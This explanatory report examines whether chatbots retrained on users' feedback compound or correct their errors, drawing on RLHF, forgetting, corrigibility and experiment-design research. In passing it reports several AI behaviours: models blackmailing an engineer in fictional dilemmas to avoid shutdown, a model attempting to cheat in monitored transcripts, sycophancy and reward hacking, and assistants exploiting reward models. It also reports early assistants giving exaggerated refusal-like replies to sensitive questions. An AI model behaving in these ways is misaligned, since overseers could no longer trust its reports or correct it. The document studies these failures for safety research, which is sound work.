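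The study tested three systems. In the first, the language model guessed facts about users and items to help the recommender. In the second, it invented additional choices for the training data, and in the third, it recommended items directly. Bias towards popular items generally increased over the five periods. The third system also recommended titles or businesses that didn't exist, at rates from 4 percent for films to 13 percent for businesses.

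Retraining often failed to correct errors but did not make them much worse. On the film data, for example, the language model's error rate in guessing users' occupations stayed above roughly 93 percent throughout. It guessed that 85.9 percent of users were male at the start and 86.8 percent at the end.

Park and colleagues then replaced half of the simulated choices with real choices made by the same people. The table shows how this affected the system that recommended films directly. Recall is the share of people's real choices that the system recommended. Attention is a rough guide to which parts of a user's history most influence the model's output.

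| Choices added in each period | Change in recall from period 1 to period 5 | Users for whom an earlier recommendation received the most attention |
|---|---|---|
| All from the system's recommendations | Down by up to 6.2% | 86–92% |
| Half recommendations, half real choices | Up 23.7% | 45–65% |

Mixing in genuine choices clearly reduced bias and invented items, but did not eliminate them. The fall in attention to earlier recommendations is less impressive than it looks, because the mixed data contained only half as many of them. The improvement in recall is more informative, because recall rose instead of falling.

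The genuine choices acted as trusted data because people had made them years before the simulated recommender existed. A live product has no such record of what its users would have chosen without it. If a chatbot has wrongly persuaded someone that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, their next message is still written by a human but is influenced by the chatbot. Keeping human messages in the training data may therefore protect a chatbot less than keeping genuine choices protected Park and colleagues' recommender.

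### Diversity and better judgement

Other evidence suggests that users don't simply become more alike. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) separately analysed what people asked for and how they phrased it in about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. Within about five conversations, a typical regular user settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests. Different users settled on different ones, and the average distance between users' phrasing did not shrink as they gained experience. Users also kept bringing new kinds of tasks, roughly two for every three conversations.

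Users began experimenting with their phrasing again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a new release can change users' behavior as well as the model's. This is only indirect evidence against lock-in, because people can phrase requests differently and still come to share the same false belief.

Strong habits could slow both the growth of errors and their correction. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users completed at most 2 percent more of their tasks as they gained experience, although the program that judged completion was unreliable. This result gives little support to the idea that people naturally become much better at using chatbots. None of these studies tested whether users learn to spot a chatbot's factual mistakes.

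Glickman and Sharot's experiments are more encouraging. In the original group, the tendency to see faces as sad shrank with practice, with "more sad" answers falling from 57 percent in the first block to 52 percent in the later ones. In the test with moving dots, working with the accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so their own judgement had improved. In a follow-up with only the accurate algorithm, participants kept improving over five blocks. If an accurate chatbot has the same effect, its users will become better judges of the next version, and w will fall from round to round.

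## What must be in place for errors to be corrected?

Users' better judgement corrects a chatbot only if it reaches the training data and the effect lasts. Before a later version stops telling people on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine, six conditions have to hold:

1. Someone notices that the answer is wrong.
2. Their judgement is independent of the chatbot's own mistake.
3. In training, the correction outweighs the approval of people who liked the answer.
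4. The correction extends to the same danger described in other words, but not to people who can safely take ibuprofen.
5. Later rounds do not erase it.
6. The developer can stop or withdraw a version that turns out to be worse.

Users' reactions alone could meet the first five conditions, and the loop would then correct itself. Developers can also meet them by hiring experts, changing how much each signal counts or writing new examples, and the repairs at Cursor, Meta and OpenAI all needed such steps. Only developers can stop or withdraw a release.

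### Noticing the error

Users often let errors pass, as they did with most of the bad messages on BlenderBot 3's website.

Even when people notice a fault, their feedback may give them no way to indicate a better answer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes such a case at Anthropic, which trained assistants on the choices of paid crowdworkers. At one stage, many of these assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

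The cause was the crowdworkers' instructions. To collect data about harm, the researchers had asked them to provoke the assistant and pick the more harmful of two replies. The reward model learned from these choices what an assistant should avoid, and a flat refusal was an easy way to avoid it. But the choices gave little guidance on how to reply thoughtfully to a hostile user, and more such choices would not have helped. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and they planned to have crowdworkers pick the best reply in future. Developers made this correction because only they could change what the crowdworkers were asked.

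### Judgement that doesn't come from the model

If a model supplies its own corrections, it may confirm the mistakes it makes most consistently. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained open models to misbehave, producing 108 faulty models. They then trained these for one round with seven methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. One method kept whichever of three answers the model was most confident about, and another had the model revise its own draft.

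Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in about 80 percent of runs. But every method increased sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum, more often than it reduced it. Africa and Mani argue that this difference arises because training a model to agree with itself tends to remove a fault that appears only some of the time, but can reinforce one that appears every time.

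Human judgement is more independent, but users can adopt a chatbot's errors, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did. A drug reference or a program's test results would be a better check, since neither is affected by what the chatbot has told people. Bai and colleagues did not expect human feedback to be the best way to make a model honest, and noted that many sources of truth don't depend on human judgement.

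### Fresh labels on the newest version

A reward model learns from comparisons between replies that earlier versions of the chatbot wrote. Training then pushes the chatbot towards replies that score higher than almost any of those, which is where the reward model's accuracy matters most and where it tends to go wrong. To test this, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, then trained an assistant to score well with one of them. The two models agreed at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the one used in training was scoring the assistant higher than the other was, a sign that the assistant had begun to exploit that model's particular mistakes.

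The reward model's errors can be corrected by having people compare the newest version's replies, because those include the ones the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model scores the reassuring reply about ibuprofen two points above the accurate one, which means it predicts that people will prefer the reassuring reply 88 percent of the time. If raters who can look up the interaction choose that reply only 30 percent of the time, training on enough of their choices will turn the two-point lead into a deficit of about 0.85 points. If raters can't look it up and choose the reassuring reply 88 percent of the time, training on their choices will preserve the mistaken two-point lead.

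Roughly once a week, Anthropic gave crowdworkers its best current assistant, added their new comparisons to the existing data, and trained new reward models and a new assistant. Because reinforcement learning tends to make replies less varied, the team kept several versions in use at once.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistants to earlier ones, but the newer assistants had also learned from about 20 percent more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two assistants for helpfulness that differed only in their data. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of early models' replies. The other learned from the same number, split equally among early models' replies, replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and replies from the weekly versions. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. Labels on newer versions therefore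 improved the assistant more than the same number of labels on older versions, at least when paid raters supplied them.

The final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices 74 percent of the time on replies from early models and 67 percent on replies from the later weekly versions, probably because choosing between two good replies is harder.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of training to find out which design choices matter. They trained a chatbot with 410 million weights against small reward models, with a reward model of 7 billion weights standing in for human raters. In the first round, prolonged training drove the chatbot's score from the simulated rater below zero. When each round used fresh labels and restarted the chatbot from the same original model, that score stayed positive even after prolonged training.

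| Design choice | What worked best | How the alternatives did |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels train the reward model | All labels from every round | The latest labels alone, or a sample of fixed size, helped less |
| How to use earlier reward models | Little difference when reward models were small | Combining several helped more when they were larger |
| Where each new version starts | The original model | Continuing from the latest version failed to recover from early over-training; blending the two sets of weights recovered in most runs but not the worst ones |

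Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and the chatbot still exploited the reward model slightly after four rounds. The simulated rater also defined what counted as a good reply, so the experiments test whether a reward model can keep up with its raters' judgments, assuming those judgments are right.

Restarting from the original model limits how far training can build on earlier rounds, and it can't block errors passed on through the training data. In *Break Step* (2026), each generation of a small language model restarted from the same base but trained on text from the previous generation. Five of the eight models tested drifted slowly, and after three generations their perplexity was between a third higher and about double. The other three lost coherence.

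Labels can also go out of date because people's standards change. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers fitted an AI evaluator to one wave of human ratings and used it to select research ideas for a second wave. The selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. But the rating of an unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points between waves, so the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this shift.

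### Outweighing approval

A few written corrections can fail to overcome widespread approval, even when every correction is right. Suppose users approve 90 percent of wrong answers and 80 percent of right ones, as in the earlier example. For a share c of wrong answers, a user instead writes the right answer, and the developer adds it to the training data. If o is the odds of error, the next version's odds are

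o′ = o × w / (r + c × o).

The odds of a wrong answer settle at (w − r)/c. If users correct 5 percent of wrong answers, the chatbot ends up wrong 67 percent of the time, and if they correct 10 percent, it ends up wrong half the time. Users can correct a mistake only when the chatbot makes it, so corrections become rarer as the mistake does, and approval then makes the mistake more common again.

A correction has more effect if it changes how the developer treats other copies of the same answer. A reward model that learns from one pharmacist's message might give low scores to similar replies that other users liked. In this example, the error eventually disappears if the developer discards more than 11 percent of the approved wrong answers, the same threshold as for trusted data. A filter against hostile users can have the opposite effect by removing the few people who were right, as SafetyMix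 showed.

### Extending a correction to other cases

Training on examples of a mistake may teach a model to avoid it only in similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test almost to zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the test's dilemmas.

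Other developers' corrections have also spread beyond their training examples. OpenAI trained a model on conversations that showed beneficial traits, such as planning for what could go wrong. The model improved on tests unlike its training data and became harder to steer towards bad behaviour. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found ways to reduce ten kinds of fault in other models, including sycophancy and reward hacking, closing 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen during the research, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

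In all these experiments, researchers chose which fault to repair. A thumbs-down gives the next version of the model much less to generalise from. If a user presses it after the answer about ibuprofen, the model could learn to warn about bleeding, to stop discussing medicines, or to sound more sympathetic. The pharmacist's explanation would rule out some of these lessons, which is another reason to prefer written corrections to thumbs.

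### Keeping corrections through later rounds

Once a chatbot stops recommending ibuprofen to people on warfarin, users stop complaining about that answer, so the next batch of data may contain nothing to reinforce the correction. Alexa's rewriting system got into a similar cycle, dropping a rule because it worked and then having to relearn it. Training on other subjects can also overwrite the correction, which researchers call forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, warns that every round of updating can erode what earlier rounds established.

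The training method affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools in separate experiments. Some copies learned by imitating example answers and others by reinforcement learning on their own answers. The reinforcement learning copies kept almost all of their earlier abilities. The imitation copies could match them on the new task only by losing some of those abilities, and the losses were largest in the mathematics experiment.

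Forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this on the new task using KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to possible answers. It accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images and 71 percent with language models. Reinforcement learning moves a model less because it adjusts the likelihood of answers that the model already gives. In the toy experiment, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the original model already tended to output.

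This result favours deployment loops that use on-policy data, but it covers one new task at a time. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on five tasks in succession, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy for a model with 4 billion weights.

| Training method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
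|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a penalty for change on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning (GSPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning forgot less than imitation, but it still forgot a lot. The usual penalty for change did not reliably help across model sizes. Luo and colleagues explain why with a limit on how much average reward a model can lose on an old task:

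loss ≤ B × √(H × D / 2).

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average change in the model's word-by-word predictions on the old task. The usual penalty measures change on the new task, so it protects old skills only if the tasks are similar. For example, if hardly anyone asked a chat product about warfarin this month, a penalty calculated on this month's conversations would miss a change in its answers about warfarin.

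Their own method needs no old data. After each task, it identifies the weights that moved most and penalises later changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights made almost no difference. But the method preserves whatever the model learned earlier, which in a deployment loop could include an error that users liked.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can forget even while it trains on a fixed set of questions. In the kind of reinforcement learning it studied, the model writes several answers to a question and learns from the differences in their scores. If all the answers are right, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from that question, so training on other questions can gradually erode the skill. If the model then stops producing any right answers, the scores again don't differ, and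 it can't recover.

To isolate this effect, the researchers saved successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and trained two new copies to imitate them, one in the original order and one in random order. In all six combinations of model and subject, the copy trained in the original order lost more of what it had learned. In competition mathematics, for example, one copy trained in the original order solved 51.9 percent of problems within 64 attempts, while the copy trained in random order solved 59.4 percent.

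The remedy was replay, which mixes earlier successes into current training. It reduced forgetting in all six combinations, though accuracy on the first attempt rose in only three of them. Replay also reduced forgetting during reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues used an automatic checker to identify successes. If a chatbot's developer relied on users' approval instead, replay would preserve errors that users liked along with corrections.

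Replaying old data protects a correction only if the data are relevant to it. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal data with training on general data and found that the general data did not consistently reduce forgetting. Williams and colleagues' safety data may have failed for the same reason. To keep the warfarin correction, a developer would do better to replay questions about drug interactions than to add more data of every kind.

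### Stopping or withdrawing a bad version

The first safeguard is a check before release, such as the safety study that the BlenderBot 3 researchers required for any model trained on their new conversations. The check needs tests that don't depend on users' approval, and the people running it need the authority to block a version that users like. OpenAI's checks on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o fell short of both requirements.

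Developers can also limit how much a model changes in each round. Suppose each new version in the small model moves only a tenth of the way towards the result of a full update. An error then takes about ten times as many rounds to grow to a given size, but also about ten times as many to disappear. The limit gives developers more time to notice an error, but it doesn't change whether the error grows.

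A staged release exposes fewer people to a bad version, but it may not reveal every error. Meta's week-long tests of its character chatbot could reveal a fall in use but could easily have missed a rare error. If a product has a million conversations a day and sends 1 percent of them to the new version, an error that affects one conversation in 10,000 will occur about once a day during the trial, and the user probably won't report it. The trial also has to run long enough for the harm to appear.

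If a faulty version is released, the developer can restore the previous weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Cleaning the data takes more work. The logs still contain the withdrawn version's conversations and users' approval of them, and training on these later could bring the fault back. To prevent this, the developer has to record which version wrote each reply and retrain any reward model that learned from the bad replies. Fast loops make recovery harder because more rounds may pass before the developer discovers a fault. If that took 20 rounds, restoring the earlier weights would also discard 20 rounds of other improvements.

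Keeping corrections separate from the main model would make them easier to remove. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) freezes the main model's weights and adds a module that adjusts the model's predictions, so removing the module restores the original model exactly. The module has 34 million weights, less than 1 percent of the number in the main model, and part of its training penalises changes to answers that were already right.

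A rollback doesn't correct errors that the earlier version already made. The next update may repeat the fault unless the developer also changes the training that caused it.

### Would a model help to correct itself?

Developers would find a model's faults more easily if the model helped look for them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that a suitable model would help. A corrigible AI system accepts correction from the people responsible for it, and in his broad sense it also helps them find its faults and stay in control.

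Christiano's argument starts from a system that tries to do what those people prefer but misunderstands some of their preferences. It can still know that they would rather be understood better, so it has a reason to help them improve it and build successors that understand them better. By contrast, a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal for its own sake has a reason to pass that goal on. He concluded that developers don't have to get the first version exactly right. If it is close enough, each version will help make the next one better, much as a ball placed anywhere in a bowl rolls towards the bottom. He called this range of starting points a basin of attraction. A chatbot inside it might flag its own answer about ibuprofen for review, even after the user had pressed thumbs-up.

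*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that this process will fix the faults that tests can reveal and then stall. It compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can repair every leak they find, but unless they understand how the ocean differs from the lake, the ship may still break up in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. AI developers mostly lack that understanding, and the easiest way to stop bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, which may remove the evidence of a fault without fixing it. A helpful model would not solve this, because it too would have to guess how it would behave in untested conditions. The essay accepts that each repair improves the chance of success a little, but expects the benefit to level off quickly.

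Other criticisms concern the people the model is supposed to follow. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside simple cases, a strongly corrigible system would first need to work out what humans value. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* asks whether people's values have their own basin of attraction, within which errors tend to be corrected. If they don't, a model that faithfully follows its overseers could preserve their mistakes.

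Correcting errors in a deployment loop also depends on whose corrections the model accepts. A sycophantic chatbot gives way when users object, even when they are wrong. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, which defends corrigibility, discusses the complaint that a model that won't resist attempts to turn it evil is easily turned evil. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tests whether twelve language models accept correction without being exploitable. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) restricts corrigibility to changes requested through designated channels. This would exclude a stranger who argues with the chatbot, but when a developer trains on users' reactions, the stranger's feedback arrives through the developer's own channel.

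Few experiments bear on Christiano's argument directly. Hudson changes an AI agent's goal so that it pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could block updates without penalty, which means that actually blocking one gains it nothing. Agents with this goal accepted correction in simple grid-based games, and so did language models that were given the goal as an instruction. These results suggest that developers can remove a reason to resist correction, but a model that doesn't resist may still do nothing to find its own faults. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes training models with corrigibility as their only goal, but it is only a research plan.

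Anthropic's work on automated repair offers some evidence that a model can help correct a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on alignment tests. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72 percent.

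The developers chose the faults, the tests and the rules, so Sonnet 5 did not have to discover what was wrong. It also needed supervision, since a monitor that read about 1,600 transcripts from the wider project found attempts to cheat in 39. Anthropic did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the repaired model did not repair a successor, so the experiment did not test Christiano's prediction about successive versions.

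## How could one tell whether errors are compounding in a live system?

Suppose a chatbot has been retrained ten times on its users' reactions. It gets more thumbs-up than before, more people use it, and nearly every version beat the previous one in a live test. All of this could be true whether its factual errors had shrunk or compounded.

### Why ordinary product measures can't answer the question

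Approval is a poor measure of whether errors are compounding because the loop trains the chatbot to get approval. In the small model, average approval rose for both the chatbot that improved and the one that got worse. A reward model's scores have the same weakness if that model was also used in training, as it was for BlenderBot 3x.

The group of users giving approval also changes. If users who get bad answers leave, complaints fall even though the answers are no better, and new users can keep total usage from falling.

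Live tests usually compare a new version only with the one it would replace, as Meta's week-long tests of its character chatbot did. Nie and colleagues report that engagement grew strongly over the whole series of public releases, but acknowledge that the model updates don't explain all of the growth. The product was also changing, and version 9's new ability to draw pictures on request by itself raised engagement breadth by 1.7 percent. Without a group of users who stayed on an early version, nobody can separate the effect of repeated retraining from everything else.

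The published tests of general ability stop before the public launch. Version 7 of the chatbot scored 50.5 percent on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0 percent for the Llama model it started from. These tests can't show whether the eight later rounds with the public widened that gap or closed it.

### How many rounds and how many answers

Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and the error rate grows by a twentieth each round. To detect the change, a developer has experts judge n answers from the original version and n from the latest. The usual standards are 5 percent significance (the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed) and 80 percent power (the chance of detecting a real change). If the two error rates are p and q, the developer needs about

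n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)².

| Rounds since the original | Error rate | Judged answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25% | 122,000 |
| 2 | 5.5% | 30,000 |
| 5 | 6.4% | 4,400 |
| 10 | 8.1% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 13.3% | 190 |

A two-round study that judged 1,000 answers from each version would detect this error only about 8 percent of the time. After ten rounds, the same number of answers would usually be enough to detect it. But a developer who compared version 10 only with version 9 would need about 76,000 answers from each, because the error rate differs by only 0.4 percentage points between them.

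Short studies can also mislead about the direction of a trend. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes five rounds in which researchers retrained a reward model on new preference data and then trained the original model against it. A bias grew rapidly in each of the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. A study that stopped after round two would have missed this slowdown, however many answers it examined.

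If the judges miss a tenth of wrong answers and mark 5 percent of right ones as wrong, the ten-round comparison needs about 2,100 answers from each version instead of 1,000. Running a separate test after each of ten rounds also creates up to a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so the developer should decide in advance which comparison counts.

### An experiment that could answer it

A developer could start with one released model and run three copies side by side, each with its own randomly assigned users:

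| Copy | What happens in each round |
|---|---|
| Frozen reference | Nothing changes |
| Retrained without feedback | It trains on its own conversations, with users' reactions shuffled at random among the replies |
| Retrained with feedback | It trains on its own conversations and users' real reactions |

Shuffling keeps the amount of training the same but removes the link between a reply and the reaction to it. If both retrained copies get worse at the same rate, the cause is something about retraining, not users' approval. If only the copy trained on real feedback gets worse, users' reactions are the cause. If that copy improves and the one trained on shuffled feedback doesn't, users are correcting errors.

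A rising error rate may come from a single bad round, as with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. To check whether earlier rounds are making later ones worse, the developer could take two copies of the original model after round ten and train one on conversations from the frozen reference and the other on conversations from the latest version. In the small model, training on the reference's conversations would add one round's worth of error, while training on the latest version's would add eleven rounds' worth.

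Each kind of retraining needs several chains, because chance affects how a chain turns out. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted traits such as sycophancy and superstitious optimism in small models, then trained each version on its predecessor's output. In one series, superstitious optimism grew when planted with 24 examples but faded almost to nothing by the sixth round when planted with 26. If the final error rates of identical chains varied with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, detecting a rise from 5 to 8.1 percent would take about eight chains of each kind, no matter how many answers the experts judged.

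The experiment must also use the product's training method, because the method can affect whether errors compound. Roe and colleagues planted traits in models and trained each new version to imitate the previous one for up to 20 rounds. Most of the traits persisted or faded. With preference training that favoured the latest version's replies over the original model's, traits reliably grew only when each round continued from the latest weights. They mostly didn't grow when each round restarted from the original model. These experiments had no users, so the preference for newer replies was an assumption.

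The copies' training data must stay separate, because the comparison is distorted when two systems in a live test learn from each other's data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan and Lin, 2023) calls this distortion "symbiosis bias" and reports it in a large test of a real recommender system. If a chatbot that flatters its users also trains on conversations with one that doesn't, the two will look more alike than if each had trained only on its own conversations. Separation leaves each copy with less data, and *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes it as often infeasible. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes instead training each system on the shared data but giving more weight to examples that its own group was likely to produce.

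### What to measure

The main test would be a fixed set of questions with known answers that the developer never uses for training. Judges should see answers from all versions of the model mixed together and unlabeled, because people's standards can change over time. A saved reward model would be a poor substitute for these judges. One of Meta's reward models, trained on comparisons up to September 2024, matched annotators' choices in live chats 61 percent of the time on the newest batch in its training data. On the next three batches, the match rate was 50 to 51 percent, about as good as guessing.

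Fixed questions will miss errors on subjects people have only recently started asking about. The developer should also draw a random sample of current conversations, have the frozen reference answer the same questions, and ask experts to judge both sets of answers.

Some errors show up only later. A developer could contact a random sample of users after a month and ask whether they followed the chatbot's advice and what happened. The sample should include people who have stopped using the chatbot, since they may have left because of the advice.

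An average could hide harm to a small group, as it did when only 2 percent of Williams and colleagues' simulated users were exploitable. A developer sampling at random would have to judge 50,000 answers to get 1,000 that were given to a group that size. It would do better to sample more heavily from groups it has reason to worry about and report their results separately.

To test whether the loop can correct a known mistake, the developer could train all three copies to make a few harmless false claims before the experiment, the way Roe and colleagues planted traits. One claim might be easy to spot, such as the wrong release year for a famous film, and another might be flattering, such as that people who ask about chess tend to have unusually good memories. If the wrong year fades and the flattering claim spreads, users are correcting only the errors they notice and dislike. A claim that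 disappears might still be dormant, like the backdoors in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, so the developer should check whether a little further training brings it back.

### Long studies with real people

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) ran a six-round experiment with several of these features. Paid crowdworkers described abstract shapes to a model, which had to pick the right three to five out of ten. The model was never told whether it had won. After each round, an unchanged copy of the underlying model guessed from the workers' messages whether they were satisfied with each move. The researchers then retrained the playing model on the moves that seemed to have satisfied the workers.

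The share of games won rose from 31 to 82 percent, though progress stalled in rounds four and five before resuming. In the last round, the researchers brought back the original model to check whether the workers had just become better at describing shapes. It won 33 percent of its games, which shows that almost all of the improvement came from the model rather than the workers.

For the first three rounds, the team ran six training methods in parallel on the same games. Five improved steadily, but the sixth got worse and began issuing invalid commands. Similar feedback can therefore help or harm a model, depending on the training method. The game has an advantage over most chats because the workers knew the right answer, while a user asking about ibuprofen, for example, usually doesn't.

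Few studies from 2025 or 2026 cover more than five rounds with real people. The clearest example is Nie and colleagues' study, which covers eight public releases. Faults such as overuse of emojis increased for a version or two and then declined, which is why they describe their process as "self-correcting". But Meta's staff spotted the overuse of emojis and changed the annotators' guidelines and the training data, so users' feedback did not correct that fault by itself.

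*SalesLoop* (2026) shows that a company can run a live test for much longer than a week, though the system it tested ranks sales leads and learns from the results rather than chatting with users. Over 160 days, the system raised the number of leads that became customers by 4.7 percent in one province and 8.7 percent in another. In the province with the smaller gain, the feedback took longer to have an effect, so a short test might have missed it. A completed sale is also a more reliable measure of success than a thumbs-up.

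### Long-term holdouts

Companies already have a tool that resembles the frozen reference, called a holdout, which is a group of users who receive none of the changes a company makes over a long period. Datadog, which sells software for running such tests, says a holdout is typically 1 to 5 percent of traffic. Comparing the holdout with users who received every change shows the cumulative effect. The company has to set up the holdout before the changes begin, so a developer that starts to worry after round ten can't make this comparison for the earlier rounds.

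Holdouts matter because early results can be temporary. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) explains that people may use a new feature heavily until the novelty wears off, or use it more as they get used to it. A change can also succeed at first and cause harm later. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a price rise that brings in more money at first. A more flattering chatbot could follow the same pattern if people enjoyed the praise for a month and then stopped trusting it.

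Running a holdout for longer doesn't fully make up for having few people in it. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (Li and Yu, 2024) derives a formula for precision in which part of the random variation persists over time, so a hundred answers to one person are less informative than one answer to each of a hundred people. If a product has a million users, a 1 percent holdout contains 10,000 people, which is plenty for the ten-round comparison above, but only about 200 of them would belong to a group that makes up 2 percent of users.

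### Simulated users

Simulated users can complete a hundred rounds in a few days without putting anyone at risk. Their value depends on whether they react as real people do, especially to wrong answers.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing the same airline and shop customers. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative, and the customer-service model completed up to 77.8 percent of tasks with them but 63.6 percent with people. One simulator, GPT-5.1, also rated the service higher than people did, by 18 percent of the scale.

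Whether errors grow or shrink in a deployment loop depends on w/r, the approval rate for wrong answers divided by the rate for right ones, so generous ratings alone don't have a predictable effect. Suppose real users approve 60 percent of wrong answers and 80 percent of right ones, while simulated users approve 80 and 90 percent. Errors shrink in both cases, but much more slowly in the simulation. If the simulated users were generous only to wrong answers, the simulated loop could compound errors that the real one would correct.

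People who leave are especially hard to simulate. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 real conversations between customers of a Chinese matchmaking service and an AI sales agent. A language model read part of each conversation and wrote the customer's next message. It imitated eventual buyers almost perfectly. Among people who never bought, 25.1 percent of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest barely helped, because the simulated buyers then became too reluctant. A simulated feedback loop with this flaw would understate how quickly a badly served group disappears from the data.

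Tests of user simulators can miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulator, such as approving broken work or forgetting the user's requirements. Four existing sets of tests caught at most six of them, and some overall scores went up when the simulator approved broken work. The researchers' own tests caught all ten, though they designed those tests to fill the gaps they had found. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites evidence that simulated users obscure differences between demographic groups, so a simulation could miss harm to a minority.

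### Public chat logs

Researchers can use the real questions and reactions in collections such as WildChat to choose realistic test questions or to estimate w and r for particular kinds of error. But these collections don't record which conversations a company used to train which version, they lack a comparison group on a frozen model, and they rarely show what happened after the chat. For these reasons, Qiu and colleagues could not tell whether retraining on users' chats had caused the changes they saw.

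### What stands in the way

Chen, Gul and colleagues paid $11,180 for 7,230 games over four weeks. A test of a general chatbot would cost far more, because the developer would have to train many chains and hire experts to judge the answers. If each judgement cost $5, checking 30,000 answers from each of two versions would cost $300,000. Waiting until round ten to check answers would reduce the cost of judging to $10,000, but the developer would have to run all ten rounds.

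Privacy limits what a developer can measure and share. To learn whether someone came to harm weeks after a medical chat, the developer has to keep the conversation, link it to a person and ask about their health. Participants should consent to this, and those who do may be more careful than average. Even when researchers have real outcomes, they may be unable to publish the conversations behind them. The sales data included verified payments, for example, but whether the chats can be released depends on a privacy review.

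The frozen reference also raises an ethical problem. If the developer learns that the reference tells people on warfarin they can take ibuprofen, it can't leave the error in place to keep the comparison clean. It could fix dangerous errors in every copy and exclude those questions from the results. It could also run the reference on current questions without showing anyone the answers, which would measure how often the reference is wrong but not how users would have reacted. The retrained copies may prove more harmful than the reference, so the developer needs a rule for ending the experiment early.

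Companies also disclose little about how they train their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they publish, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and the use of models after release were among the subjects they disclosed least about. The index covers which products supply the most user data for training and how users learn of this. A company could disclose both fully without revealing how many rounds of user feedback a model had been through or whether its errors had grown.

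Outsiders can test every new public version on the same private set of questions and see whether the error rate rises. But they can't run a copy retrained without users' feedback, so they can't tell whether that feedback caused the change.
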